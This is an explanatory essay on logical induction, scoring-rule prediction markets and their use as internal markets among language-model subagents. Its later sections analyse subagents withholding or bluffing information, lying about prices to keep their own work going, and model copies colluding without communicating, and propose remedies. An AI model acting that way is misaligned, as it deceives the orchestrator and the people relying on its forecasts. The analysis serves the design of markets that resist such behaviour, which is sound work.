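The fourth step uses a fixed-point argument, based on a rule for adjusting any list of prices. Each claim's price goes up by the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or down by the number it would sell, but never above 1 or below 0. Because the strategies are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only claims that cost 1 and sells only claims that cost 0, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm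 searches through lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to limit the firm's gain on day n to 1/2^n. Over all days, the firm gains less than 1.

The argument would fail if traders could change their orders abruptly. For example, a trader might buy the claim "the price of this claim today is below 0.5" at any price below 0.5 and sell it at any other price, so it would trade at every price. A continuous trader has to buy less and less as the price approaches the point where it starts selling, so there is a price at which it does nothing.

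A small example shows how the firm's internal disagreements make prices more coherent. Suppose the firm has only two traders, with equal weight. A stubborn trader thinks a claim and its negation are each worth 0.4, and buys 0.4 minus the price of each, where a negative number means selling. An arbitrage trader buys 1 − p − q shares of each. By symmetry the two prices are equal, and the orders cancel when

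(0.4 − p) + (1 − 2p) = 0,

which gives p = 0.467. The prices sum to 0.93, so they are still incoherent. The stubborn trader sells 0.067 shares of each claim and loses 0.0044 a day whatever is true. After 225 days, its copy with a budget of 1 has nothing left. That copy had half of the stubborn trader's weight, so both prices rise to 0.48. As copies with larger budgets run out of money, the prices move closer to 0.5.

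### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems assume that the axioms are consistent and that the deductive process eventually rules out every labelling that contradicts them. Under those conditions, the price of each claim converges to a limit. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and then rising above 0.6, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share after each fall and selling it after each rise.

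The limiting prices are coherent, meaning that they form a single probability distribution over the complete labellings consistent with the axioms. Every theorem has a limiting price of 1, every refutable claim has a limiting price of 0, and claims that the axioms can't settle have limiting prices strictly in between. The proof uses the same trades as the Dutch book arguments, except that the trader waits until the prices have nearly settled and then profits every day.

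Coherence in the limit isn't very impressive by itself. A program that priced every claim at 0 until the deductive process proved it would also give every theorem a limiting price of 1. Logical inductors differ by learning patterns before the proofs arrive. For any list of theorems that a program can write down quickly, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if proving the theorems takes far longer. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

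The same holds for links between claims, which matter more for an internal market. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each input n, the market prices three claims, one for each possible output. The sum of the day-n prices for input n approaches 1 as n grows, even though nobody has run the program on that input. Similarly, if claims come in groups of seven and exactly three in each group are true, the market learns to price each group so that the sum is about 3. Both results require that an efficient program can write down the groups of claims.

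Consider a list of claims that a program can write down quickly, each of which the axioms can prove or disprove. Suppose the market prices infinitely many of them near 0.8. Under the calibration theorem, if the fraction of those claims that are true converges, its limit is near 0.8. If the fraction keeps fluctuating, the theorem guarantees only that it returns to near 0.8 infinitely often.

The average error can keep fluctuating when claims are correlated. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on claims, where a digit of π that is too hard to calculate determines whether all the claims in a block are true or all are false. A price of 0.5 is right for each claim. But near the end of a long block of true claims, most of the claims priced at 0.5 have turned out true, so the market looks badly calibrated. They prove that the average error shrinks to zero on a sparser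 selection of claims, where an efficient program can find out whether each claim is true before the market has to price the next.

### No deadline and no practical running time

The logical induction criterion does not guarantee coherent prices on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that someone could set every price to zero on day 23, or on any finite number of days, and the sequence would remain a logical inductor. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents logical induction as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty, but the answer is incomplete for a system that needs a forecast by a certain date.

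Their particular algorithm does limit how many days can have incoherent prices, but the limit is weak. The firm gains less than 1 in total, and its other traders can lose at most 2. A trader that never risks a loss can therefore gain at most 3 × 2^k if it is number k on the list. Suppose the trader that earns 0.04 a day from prices of 0.4 and 0.4 is number 10. It can gain at most 3,072, so those prices can occur on at most 76,800 days after it joins. If it is number 100, the limit is about 10^32 days. Those days could also come at any time.

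If a theory can describe computer programs, no program can calculate deadlines by which the prices of its theorems must be close to 1. Suppose a program could calculate, for every claim, a date after which its price must stay above 0.99 if it is a theorem, and similar dates for 0.999 and every threshold closer to 1. We could then find out whether any claim is a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a price that is too low after its deadline. The proof search would eventually find any theorem. Any other claim has a limiting price below 1, so it would eventually miss a deadline. But no program can decide which claims are theorems of such a theory.

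This impossibility result doesn't cover a market on 50 yes-or-no events, where a computer could in principle check every outcome, but the amount of computation is still an obstacle. The algorithm searches for suitable prices by brute force, and even in whole cents, 50 claims would have about 10^100 possible price lists. To cap a trader's losses, it also has to find the plausible assignment of true or false to the claims that is worst for that trader, out of as many as 2^50. Both searches grow as more traders join and bring in more claims, and the price search has to become more precise every day.

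Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". They leave the algorithm's running time unspecified because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. The algorithm also cannot concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision, so it could devote its time to correcting prices that no one will ever use.

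### How it differs from the LMSR

| | LMSR | Logical induction algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the prices | A formula applied to the shares traders hold | A search for prices at which the simulated firm gains almost nothing |
| What the designer supplies | The complete outcome space | Axioms and a program that proves their consequences |
| When prices are coherent | At every moment | In the limit |
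| Most that traders can gain in total | b ln N, for N equally priced starting outcomes | Less than 1, after weighting |
| Computation | A sum over all outcomes, #P-hard for several simple kinds of bet | Brute-force search with no stated running time |

The LMSR is coherent from the start because its designer has already worked out which outcomes are possible. If the designer misses that two claims exclude each other, the LMSR will quote coherent prices over an outcome space that includes an impossible outcome. A logical inductor can start without this link built in, and its prices can come to reflect it through the deductive process and the traders' bets. This would help when subagents' claims turn out to be connected in ways nobody expected.

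A trader can also contribute to a logical inductor without knowing anything about the subject. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this one of the main ideas of their approach. Most methods that combine experts have every expert make predictions about the world, but here a program that only compares the price of a claim with the price of its negation can improve the whole market, though it would have nothing to do in an LMSR.

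The same guarantee is much harder to get from a handful of subagents, because the algorithm protects the market only against traders on its list. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the construction still works with a smaller class of traders, such as programs that run in linear time, but the market then has weaker properties. Ten language-model subagents would be a tiny class, and if none of them checked whether, for example, claims about interest rates were consistent with claims about house prices, an inconsistency could stay in the prices forever.

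The algorithm also requires every trader's orders at prices the market hasn't quoted yet. A simulated trader supplies a complete formula for these, but a language model that sees a price and replies with an order reveals only one point on its demand curve, which isn't guaranteed to be continuous. Finding a fixed point might take thousands of hypothetical questions to every subagent for each set of prices.

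### From beliefs to decisions

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to an agent that makes decisions. The agent faces a long series of choices and learns only the reward of the option it takes. It has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. For each choice, the agent also states the reward it expects. They call it a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

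- In the long run, its expected rewards are on average no higher than its actual ones.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must have good evidence against it. The agent has to have followed its recommendations often enough for the rewards to fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

In one example, the agent chooses between a known sum and a payoff equal to a distant binary digit of π. A logically omniscient agent would know the digit. If no efficient program can predict these digits better than chance, a boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the sum when it is above 0.5 and the digit when it is below.

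Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it can't afford that much. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and keeps the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose money and soon can't win, but every hypothesis receives small allowances so it can try again later.

The allowances limit how far the agent can overestimate its rewards. Under one suitable rule, hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(t × i²) in round t. Over 1,000 rounds, the allowances to all hypotheses total about 12.3. Since no hypothesis can spend more than it has, the agent's expectations can exceed its actual rewards by at most about 12.3 in total, or an average of about 0.012 per round.

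The auction also takes much less computation than the search in logical induction. If every hypothesis on the list runs within a given time limit, the agent needs only slightly more time than that, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under mild conditions it can't need less. But the guarantee on the quality of the agent's choices still holds only in the limit. They leave open whether a modified criterion could also make the agent's beliefs coherent.

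An auction is also poorly suited to combining evidence, because one winner makes each decision. Two subagents with independent evidence for the same event would compete for the right to choose, and neither would have a reason to add the other's evidence to its own.

### Proposals for markets of language models

Researchers built agents with internal markets long before language models existed. In Eric Baum's Hayek machine, programs bid for the right to take the next action. The winner pays the previous owner, acts, collects any reward and sells the right to the next winner. A program can therefore earn money by leaving the task in a state that other programs will pay for, even if it can't finish the task alone.

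Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, call this arrangement a deep market. They also propose a wide market, in which the task is divided into goods and each agent buys only the ones it can use. This resembles dividing work among subagents, but it relies on an algorithm to find prices that balance supply and demand for all the goods. They acknowledge that computing these prices is often intractable.

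They also prove that a deep market can produce the same output as a standard type of neural network. But in the proof, only agents that already perform the right calculations have any money, and they don't show that trading would make those agents rich. For language models, they suggest using markets to develop reasoning models and to trade information that would help people give better feedback during training. They did not build either, and researchers who have let language models trade on forecasts have mostly used scoring-rule markets.

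### Traders that train a language model

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) uses traders to make a single language model's answers consistent, rather than to combine the knowledge of several models. The traders bet against the model's credences during training, which penalizes the model by the amount of their guaranteed profit. They are formulas or a small neural network, not language models.

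Each trader can bet on only a few claims at a time, up to a fixed maximum. This limit lets a computer check in polynomial time whether any trader has a guaranteed profit, whereas checking full coherence is NP-complete. It also lets some contradictions survive, such as the one in the earlier weather example, where only a trader who can bet on all three claims has a guaranteed profit.

Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training makes some contradictions inevitable. Suppose half the authors in the training text assert a claim and half deny it, and the style of a passage identifies its author's view 75% of the time. A model that predicts the text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.75 in one style and 0.25 in the other. If a user asks the same question in both styles, a trader can sell the claim at 0.75, buy it back at 0.25 and keep 0.5. Two subagents with the same evidence could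 disagree in the same way because the orchestrator worded their instructions differently.

Some evidence suggests that wording has large effects. *Dutch Books for Language Models* reports that irrelevant details in a prompt can increase the incoherence of a model's forecasts tenfold. In Dragonevskiy's tests of four small models, credences were usually close to coherent when every question had the same format. But when the same claims appeared in both a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format, traders could earn an average guaranteed profit of 0.15 per unit staked against a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

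Dragonevskiy then trained that model against traders who compared either a claim with its negation or one claim in two formats. In the first experiment, two of the four runs failed. Some of the models gave every claim a credence of about 0.5, and others gave extreme credences that agreed with each other but not with the facts. A second experiment added a quadratic penalty for wrong credences on claims with known answers. The table compares the original model with the averages of ten runs for each kind of training, all tested on new claims.

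| | Original model | Trained on facts only | Trained on facts, with traders and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed profit from a claim and its negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Guaranteed profit across formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

Training on facts alone made the model more accurate but slightly less coherent. Training with the traders and the penalty removed nearly all contradictions between claims and their negations without reducing accuracy. Part of that improvement came from the penalty, which on its own reduced the median profit to 0.118. The penalty did not reduce contradictions across formats, so the reduction there came from the traders.

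In these runs, a formula calculated the traders' best bets. Dragonevskiy also tried a small neural network that had to choose between genuine arbitrage opportunities and decoys without being told which were which. It learned to put 75% of its bets on the genuine ones, up from about half, and the model it trained became about as coherent as those trained using the formula. This is encouraging for markets where nobody has listed all the links, although here the network only had to choose from a short list that included every opportunity.

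The method was less reliable on a model with 7 billion parameters. It again removed the contradictions between claims and their negations, but one of the four runs lost most of its accuracy on facts. Dragonevskiy found that the original 7-billion-parameter model had looked almost perfectly coherent within a single format at least partly because it gave most claims a credence close to 0 or 1. A trader who looks only for contradictions cannot profit from such a model's factual mistakes.

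## What theory says about strategic traders

Mistakes about facts disappear from prices only if traders who know better have a reason to bet against them. Under the LMSR, a trader who thinks only about the current trade always has that reason. A subagent that will trade again may do better by first withholding its information or misleading the others. Economists study such traders by looking for equilibria, in which no trader could gain by changing only its own strategy.

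### When prices come to reflect everything

In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) proves that a market can combine what its traders know even when they plan ahead. In his model, traders take turns in a scoring-rule market for an unlimited number of rounds. They care only about expected profit, and their pooled information determines the answer. They also share a common prior, meaning they held the same credences before learning anything privately. If the security is "separable", then in every equilibrium the price converges to the value that all their information implies, whatever the starting price.

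A security is non-separable if there is a common prior under which its value is uncertain, yet every trader has the same expected value for it regardless of their private information. Otherwise, it is separable.

A market can fail to combine what its traders know. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, each of two traders sees a different one, and a security pays 1 if the coins land on different sides. Together the traders know what the security will pay, but each trader's credence that it will pay 1 is 0.5, whichever side they see. If the price starts at 0.5, neither trader expects to gain from any trade, so neither reveals anything and the price never moves.

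To see why this can't happen with a separable security, imagine an observer who knows the traders' strategies and sees every price, but has no private information. The observer's credences must eventually settle, because a rational forecaster cannot expect its future credences to drift in a known direction. If they settled while the security's value was still in doubt, separability means that at least one trader would sometimes disagree with the price and could make a profit of at least some fixed size in any late round. A trader who passes up that profit forever isn't maximising profit, so the doubt has to disappear.

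The two-coin failure depends on a finely balanced prior. If each coin shows heads 51% of the time, the first trader can gain by moving the price, and the move reveals how its coin landed. But with b = 100 the trader expects to earn only about 0.02, so even a tiny cost of trading would keep the price near 0.5.

Many useful claims are separable. Ostrovsky shows that these include claims that are true in exactly one outcome and claims that at least a given number of the traders' separate findings are positive, such as two out of three. However, whether a security is separable usually depends on what each trader knows. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, prove that only two kinds of security are separable whatever the traders know. One pays one amount in a single outcome and a different amount in all the others. The other pays its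 highest amount in one outcome, its lowest in another, and something in between everywhere else.

Their remedy is to let traders buy more information before each trade. As the information gets cheaper, the price of any security that pays a different amount in every outcome eventually reflects all the traders' information, regardless of what they knew at first. Most yes-or-no claims don't meet this condition, because they pay the same amount in many outcomes. Suppose our two coins are linked so that they differ 99.9% of the time, though each is still fair. Both traders have a credence of 0.999 that the coins differ, whatever they see. With b = 100, learning the answer would earn a trader only 0.8 on average, so neither will buy it if it costs 1. That failure is mild, since a price of 0.999 misleads people in only one case in a thousand.

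A better solution is a combinatorial market, where traders can also bet on each coin separately. Each trader then raises the price of the outcome it saw to nearly 1. Because all the prices come from one distribution, the price of "the coins differ" moves to nearly 0 or 1. An internal market would need securities on the individual facts that subagents find for this to work.

### How well copies of a model fit the assumptions

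Copies of one model meet some of these assumptions better than people do. They had the same training, so they should start with nearly the same credences if their instructions are worded alike. The designer can also make trading profit their only explicit reward. Whether they plan ahead may not matter much, since Ostrovsky shows that prices of separable securities also converge when traders think only about the current trade. The language models in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* withheld information from one another but did not seem able to plan ahead.

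The requirement that traders know how to interpret a price is harder to meet. The theorem assumes they know what kinds of evidence the others might have. A subagent doesn't know this if it has never been told the overall question or what the other subagents are reading. Suppose ten copies read the same article, which favours a claim 4 to 1, and each treats the current price as evidence independent of the article. Starting from even odds, they would push the odds to more than a million to one.

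Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that separable securities may also fail to aggregate information when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike ambiguity. For example, a subagent might be sure only that a probability lies between 0.4 and 0.7, and judge each trade by the worst case in that range. It would not move the price from either 0.45 or 0.65, so the starting price can affect the result. Galanis et al. define a narrower class of "strongly separable" securities that avoids the problem.

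The theorem also puts no limit on how long traders take to reveal what they know, which matters because an internal market has to close. How long they take depends on how each trader's evidence relates to the others'.

### When it pays to wait or bluff

The table compares two cases with b = 100. In both, two subagents each trade once and report honestly. In the first case, each has a separate clue to a yes-or-no question that starts at 0.5. In the second, each sees one fair coin, and the claim "both coins show heads" starts at 0.25.

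| Evidence | Expected profit from trading first | Expected profit from trading second |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate clues, each right 80% of the time | 19.3 | 12.6 |
| One coin each | 21.6 | 34.7 |

A trader with a clue does better going first, because the second clue partly repeats what the price already shows. Going second is better when each trader sees one of two coins, because a trader who sees heads can't tell whether the claim is true until it knows how the other coin landed.

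Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) prove theorems about this contrast for the LMSR in *Gaming Prediction Markets*. One covers conditionally independent clues, where one trader's clue gives no hint of the other's once the truth is fixed. For example, if the question is whether a factory used good materials, the clues could be customers' reports of whether their product broke. With such clues and a fixed number of trades, the only equilibrium is for everyone to trade honestly at the first opportunity.

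Bluffing with clues loses more than it gains. Suppose a subagent with credence 0.8 pushes the price to 0.2, waits for the other subagent to react, and then corrects the price. On average, it loses 63.9 on the first trade and gains 56.0 on the second, for a net loss of 7.9, whereas honest trading would have earned it 19.3.

Traders' private signals can also be independent without conditioning on the outcome, like votes that together decide an election. Trading honestly from the start is then not an equilibrium if any trader trades more than once. Even with unlimited rounds, no equilibrium reveals all of the traders' information after a finite number of trades.

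*Gaming Prediction Markets* works out one bluff exactly. Two traders each see a fair coin, and the claim pays if both coins are heads. The first trader moves, then the second, then the first again. On its first move, the first trader must either be honest or act as if it had seen heads. When it sees tails, it bluffs a third of the time. The second trader allows for this, so if it has heads itself, it raises the price only to 0.75 instead of 1. The bluffer then sells the claim down to zero. With b = 100, the bluff costs 40.5 at first and earns back 138.6 half the time, so it gains 28.8 on average, exactly what honesty would have earned.

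Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, give a more general account. They measure the value of evidence by how much it improves the expected score. Pieces of evidence are substitutes if each is worth less the more a trader already knows, and complements if each is worth more. Two identical reports are substitutes, since the second adds nothing. If traders are predicting whether two fair coins landed differently, the results of the two flips are complements, because seeing only one doesn't help predict the answer.

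Strategic traders can also release partial or noisy hints, so the theorems require the same pattern to hold for hints. If it does, and each trader's evidence can be worked out from its trades, every trader reveals everything as soon as possible when the evidence is strict substitutes and delays as long as possible when it is strict complements. The converses also hold, so if the evidence doesn't meet the condition for substitutes, for example, some order of trading has no equilibrium in which everyone reveals immediately.

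How a developer splits a task therefore affects how the subagents will trade. If subagents search independently for the same answer, their information will tend to be substitutes. It will tend to be complements if each checks a different step of an argument whose conclusion needs every step. Unfortunately, a market could add most in the second case, because no subagent can answer the question alone.

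Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their evidence isn't independent given the true outcome. *Gaming Prediction Markets* doesn't cover evidence that is dependent both unconditionally and given the outcome. If all the copies have exactly the same information, each tries to trade first.

A designer can't always fix the problem by choosing another scoring rule. Chen and Waggoner give broad negative results on whether some rule will turn any given set of evidence into substitutes. But there are at least three other remedies:

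- Pay less for later trades. *Gaming Prediction Markets* multiplies the profits and losses of each later round by a further discount factor. In the coin example, a factor of 0.6 would reduce the reward for silent waiting from 34.7 to 20.8, less than the 21.6 from trading at once. Some bluffing may survive, but the price approaches the right value exponentially fast. The drawback is that a subagent that finishes its reading late earns less for equally good evidence.
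- Let each subagent trade only once. Every trader is honest on its last trade, so a single trade leaves no room for bluffing. The orchestrator has to fix the order, or both coin traders will try to go second.
- Offer a security on each piece of evidence. If each coin has its own security, a trader earns 69.3 by betting on its coin, whether it goes first or second. This works only if someone eventually checks each coin, and not just the final claim.

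### Stakes in the decision

A subagent may care about what the orchestrator does with the price. Suppose its work will continue only if the market price for the work's success is at least 0.5, but the subagent believes the chance of success is 40%. If it trades last with b = 100, leaving the price at 0.5 instead of 0.4 reduces its expected profit by 2.0. Lying is therefore worthwhile if continuing the work is worth more than 2.0 to the subagent. With b = 1,000, the same lie would reduce its expected profit by 20, but the sponsor's maximum loss would also be ten times as high.

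The usual reply is that other traders can profit by correcting the price, although experiments with people have given mixed results. Those traders also need to know how the price was distorted. Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, find that a trader's outside stake in the price need not stop the market from combining information if the other traders know about the stake. In some equilibria, a trader with good news proves it by making a trade that would be too expensive for a trader with bad news. If the others are unsure whether the stake exists, and it is large enough, some information is lost because a trader who has the stake can pretend not to. An orchestrator can announce the stakes it created, but not a preference that a model picked up in training.

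### Decisions that cancel some of the bets

Even a trader with no such stake can gain by causing a bad decision. Hanson proposed decision markets, which forecast the result of each available action and cancel all bets on actions that nobody takes. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes that A's chance is 70% and that the market is right about B.

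If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, and the expert's bets correcting A's price are cancelled and earn nothing. If the expert instead raises A to 70% and pushes B down to 69%, the manager hires A. With b = 100, the expert expects to earn 2.2 on A and loses nothing on the false bet on B, because that bet is cancelled. The project's chance of success falls from 80% to 70%. According to *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, this is possible because some bets are cancelled and prices affect which ones.

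Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule removes the problem if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. Chen, Kash and colleagues extended this result to any decision rule that sometimes gives an action zero probability. They solve the problem by choosing the action partly at random and dividing each score by the probability of choosing the action taken.

Suppose the manager hires the favourite 90% of the time and the other developer 10% of the time. The market divides payments on the favourite by 0.9 and payments on the other developer by 0.1. The expert now expects to earn 2.2 for correcting A's price, whichever developer is the favourite. If the expert pushes B down to 69%, they lose an expected 3.1 and gain nothing in return.

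To keep traders honest this way, the manager must hire the weaker developer a tenth of the time and risk a larger loss. A market that could lose 69.3 can now lose 693 if the less likely developer gets the job, and reducing the chance of a random choice to 1% raises that to 6,931. An orchestrator could easily try its second-choice software design one time in ten, but nobody would want it to take a dangerous, irreversible action at random just to keep traders honest.

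*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) uses scoring rules of this kind in simulations where learning agents with different information repeatedly choose between options. The agents' situation is close to that of subagents, but the results come only from simulations.

### Prices that change the outcome

Some forecasts change the events they predict. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026), a research plan for using LMSR markets in group decisions, gives the example of voters who respond to election forecasts.

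A claim may have no correct price if its outcome depends on the price. Suppose a program has a 60% chance of failing, which repair would reduce to 10%, and an orchestrator repairs it whenever the market puts the chance of failure above 30%. Any price above 30% is too high because the program will be repaired, and any price up to 30% is too low because it won't be.

Other claims have two correct prices. Suppose a piece of work has a 70% chance of success, but the orchestrator will abandon it if the price falls below 0.5. Both 0.7 and 0 are accurate if traders expect them. With b = 100, the last trader can push the price from 0.7 to 0.01, make the orchestrator abandon the work, and collect 119 for a forecast that came true because of the trade. Cancelling all bets on abandoned work would remove this profit, but it would turn the market into a decision market, which has the problem of the two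 developers.

### Duplicate agents and collusion

Subagents are easy to copy, so a market needs to limit what copies can gain. Splitting a trade among copies gains nothing under the LMSR, because the total charge depends only on the shares outstanding before and after. Ten copies that buy in turn pay the same total as one subagent that buys everything at once.

Copies do add influence if each gets a new budget. The table shows how far they could raise a price from 0.5 when b = 100 and each can lose at most 20.

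| Number of copies | Highest price they can reach |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

The simplest fix is to make copies share the original's budget. Two Kelly bettors who each have half the wealth place the same total order as one who has all of it. Sharing the budget also stops a subagent with a poor record from getting a fresh start through a copy. An orchestrator that creates every subagent can enforce this rule, but the operator of a public market may not know which accounts belong to the same person. The rule that each subagent trades only once must also apply to a subagent and its copies together, because otherwise a copy could make the second trade.

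Copies of a subagent can distort a price even if nobody intends it. For example, suppose three risk-averse subagents with credences of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, each with a risk tolerance of 10, trade in a market with b = 10 that starts at 0.5. If they trade until none wants to change its position, the price settles at 0.41. If the orchestrator runs four copies of the first subagent instead of one, the price settles at 0.60, although the copies add no new information.

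If all the traders collude and share their profits, they still do best by making the last price as accurate as possible, because their combined profit depends only on the first and last prices. A designer could pay every subagent the group's total, so that none of them would gain by misleading another. But the market would then no longer record which subagents had been right, and Kelly betting relies on that record to give good forecasters more influence.

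The problem is worse if only some traders collude. They can act as a single trader with more evidence, and wait or bluff at the others' expense. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* cites simulations by Dou and colleagues (2025) in which AI speculators trained by reinforcement learning colluded and made financial markets less efficient. Copies of one model might not need to communicate to collude, because each can guess what the others will do from what it would do itself.

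### Claims that never resolve

An LMSR can't pay traders until someone establishes what happened, which never happens for many claims inside a task. Brown and McCormick wanted market prices for how relevant one claim is to another, but found that their LMSR couldn't settle those bets.

If claims can be checked with some effort, the orchestrator can adapt the weighting used in decision markets. It could investigate a random tenth of the claims, multiply the payments on those by ten and cancel the rest. Traders would then expect to earn the same as if it had checked every claim, as long as they can't tell which claims it will choose. The possible loss on each investigated claim would again be ten times as large.

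For claims that nobody can check, Brown and McCormick consider self-resolving markets, in which traders' own forecasts take the place of the outcome. In a simple version, if the last trader leaves the price at r, an earlier trader who moved it from p to p′ receives

b[r ln(p′/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))].

The trader does best by setting p′ to the value it expects r to have. For example, the two subagents have separate clues that are each right 80% of the time. If the first has a credence of 0.8, it expects the second's clue to agree with probability 0.68, which would raise the price to 0.94, and otherwise to disagree, which would return the price to 0.5. The probability-weighted average of those final prices is 0.8, so the first subagent does best by reporting its true credence.

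This calculation depends on the common prior. Suppose the first subagent knows that the second started from a credence of 0.2 instead of 0.5, and that the second will learn what the first found. The final price will then be either 0.8 or 0.2, with an average of 0.61, so the first subagent does best by reporting 0.61. Brown and McCormick conclude that self-resolving markets need a common prior to make traders truthful. Copies of one model may nearly share a prior, but different wording in their instructions can be enough to give them different ones.

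Even with a common prior, honesty is not the only equilibrium in this simple version. All the subagents might expect the final price to be 0.99, whatever the evidence. With b = 100, the first to move the price there from 0.5 then earns 63.7, and none of the others gains by moving it away. This can happen without any advance agreement, since a false belief that all the copies share from training would have the same effect, and the market would reward them for repeating it.

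## Markets run with people: laboratory, field and live platforms

The equilibrium theorems assume that traders draw the right conclusion from every price and can keep trading for as long as it takes. Neither assumption holds in experiments with people. Prices in laboratory markets often fail to reflect much of what the traders know. On live platforms, small price distortions can last for months, and some traders have made millions of dollars by trading on contradictory prices.

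### How much private information reaches the price

Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder published the classic laboratory test in 1988. In such designs, no single trader has enough information to work out an asset's value, but the traders together do. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0, 40 or 100, and its true value is 40. Half the traders learn that it isn't worth 0, so its expected value to them is 70. The others learn that it isn't worth 100, so its expected value to them is 20. If traders worked out each other's clues from the trading, the price would settle at 40. If they used only their own clues, the first group could bid the price up to about 70.

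Plott and Sunder reported that markets with certain features combined traders' separate clues. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports that an attempt to repeat their key findings with a larger sample largely failed. Under the original conditions, the fully informed price is very unlikely to predict trading better than a model in which traders use only their own clues. However, markets that combined features from the original experiments in a new way did aggregate information reliably, so the details of the rules seem to matter a lot.

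Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, analyzed 664 experimental markets from five studies in which the experimenters knew exactly what each trader had been told. They estimated that prices reflected nearly all the public information but less than half of the private information. This is discouraging for an internal market, because an orchestrator already has the facts it gave to every subagent and needs the market to gather what each subagent found alone.

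Evidence from outside the laboratory is similar. *How well do financial prices aggregate dispersed information?* (Bond, 2025) estimates that a single representative investor's information is much more informative than the market price. But people also trade financial assets for reasons unrelated to forecasting, so this is weaker evidence about prediction markets.

Useful knowledge may also be concentrated in a few traders. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* cites work by Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) on field markets that used the LMSR. Informed traders were a small minority, and markets that included them made better forecasts. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compares markets with prediction polls, in which forecasters state probabilities directly. Choosing elite forecasters mattered substantially more than choosing between a market and a poll. If the same holds for language models,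 the choice of models and what they read would matter more than whether they trade or are polled.

### Traders paid to distort prices

In *Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market* (2006), Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some laboratory traders to distort the price. Prices did not become less accurate, because the other traders compensated by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade. But a later laboratory study, *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), presents evidence against the view that prediction markets withstand manipulation.

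*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator who wants the price to be close to a secret target. In this model, the other traders know the target's average but not its exact value. They allow for the average, so it has no effect on the price. Their uncertainty about the exact target can make prices more accurate on average, because betting against a manipulator is profitable and gives traders a reason to become better informed.

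The argument depends on how much a trader can gain by correcting the price. Suppose the right price is 0.5 in an LMSR market with b = 100. A manipulator who raises the price to 0.55 loses 0.5 on average, and whoever moves it back can expect to gain the same amount. Raising it to 0.7 costs the manipulator 8.7 on average. Traders therefore have more reason to correct a large distortion, while a small one costs the manipulator almost nothing and may not be worth another subagent's time to investigate.

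Manipulation can also do harm without changing the price. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021, *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*), people acting as managers had to decide how far to rely on market prices. They relied on them too little when manipulators were present, and suspicion alone led them to choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the market.

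### Random shocks to 817 markets

Past manipulation attempts are hard to learn from because nobody knows what the price would otherwise have been. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, solved this problem by choosing markets at random. They used Manifold, a platform where people bet with a virtual currency that they could convert into charitable donations. In each of 817 markets, they either made a single bet that raised or lowered the price by 5 percentage points, or did nothing. They then compared the markets where they had raised the price with those where they had lowered it.

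| Time after the bets | Gap between the two groups | Share of the gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The 60-day estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 3 to 8 points), but the effect had clearly not disappeared. Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that traders quickly undo manipulation. In a 1998 experiment at racetracks, Colin Camerer placed large bets and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and their effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes.

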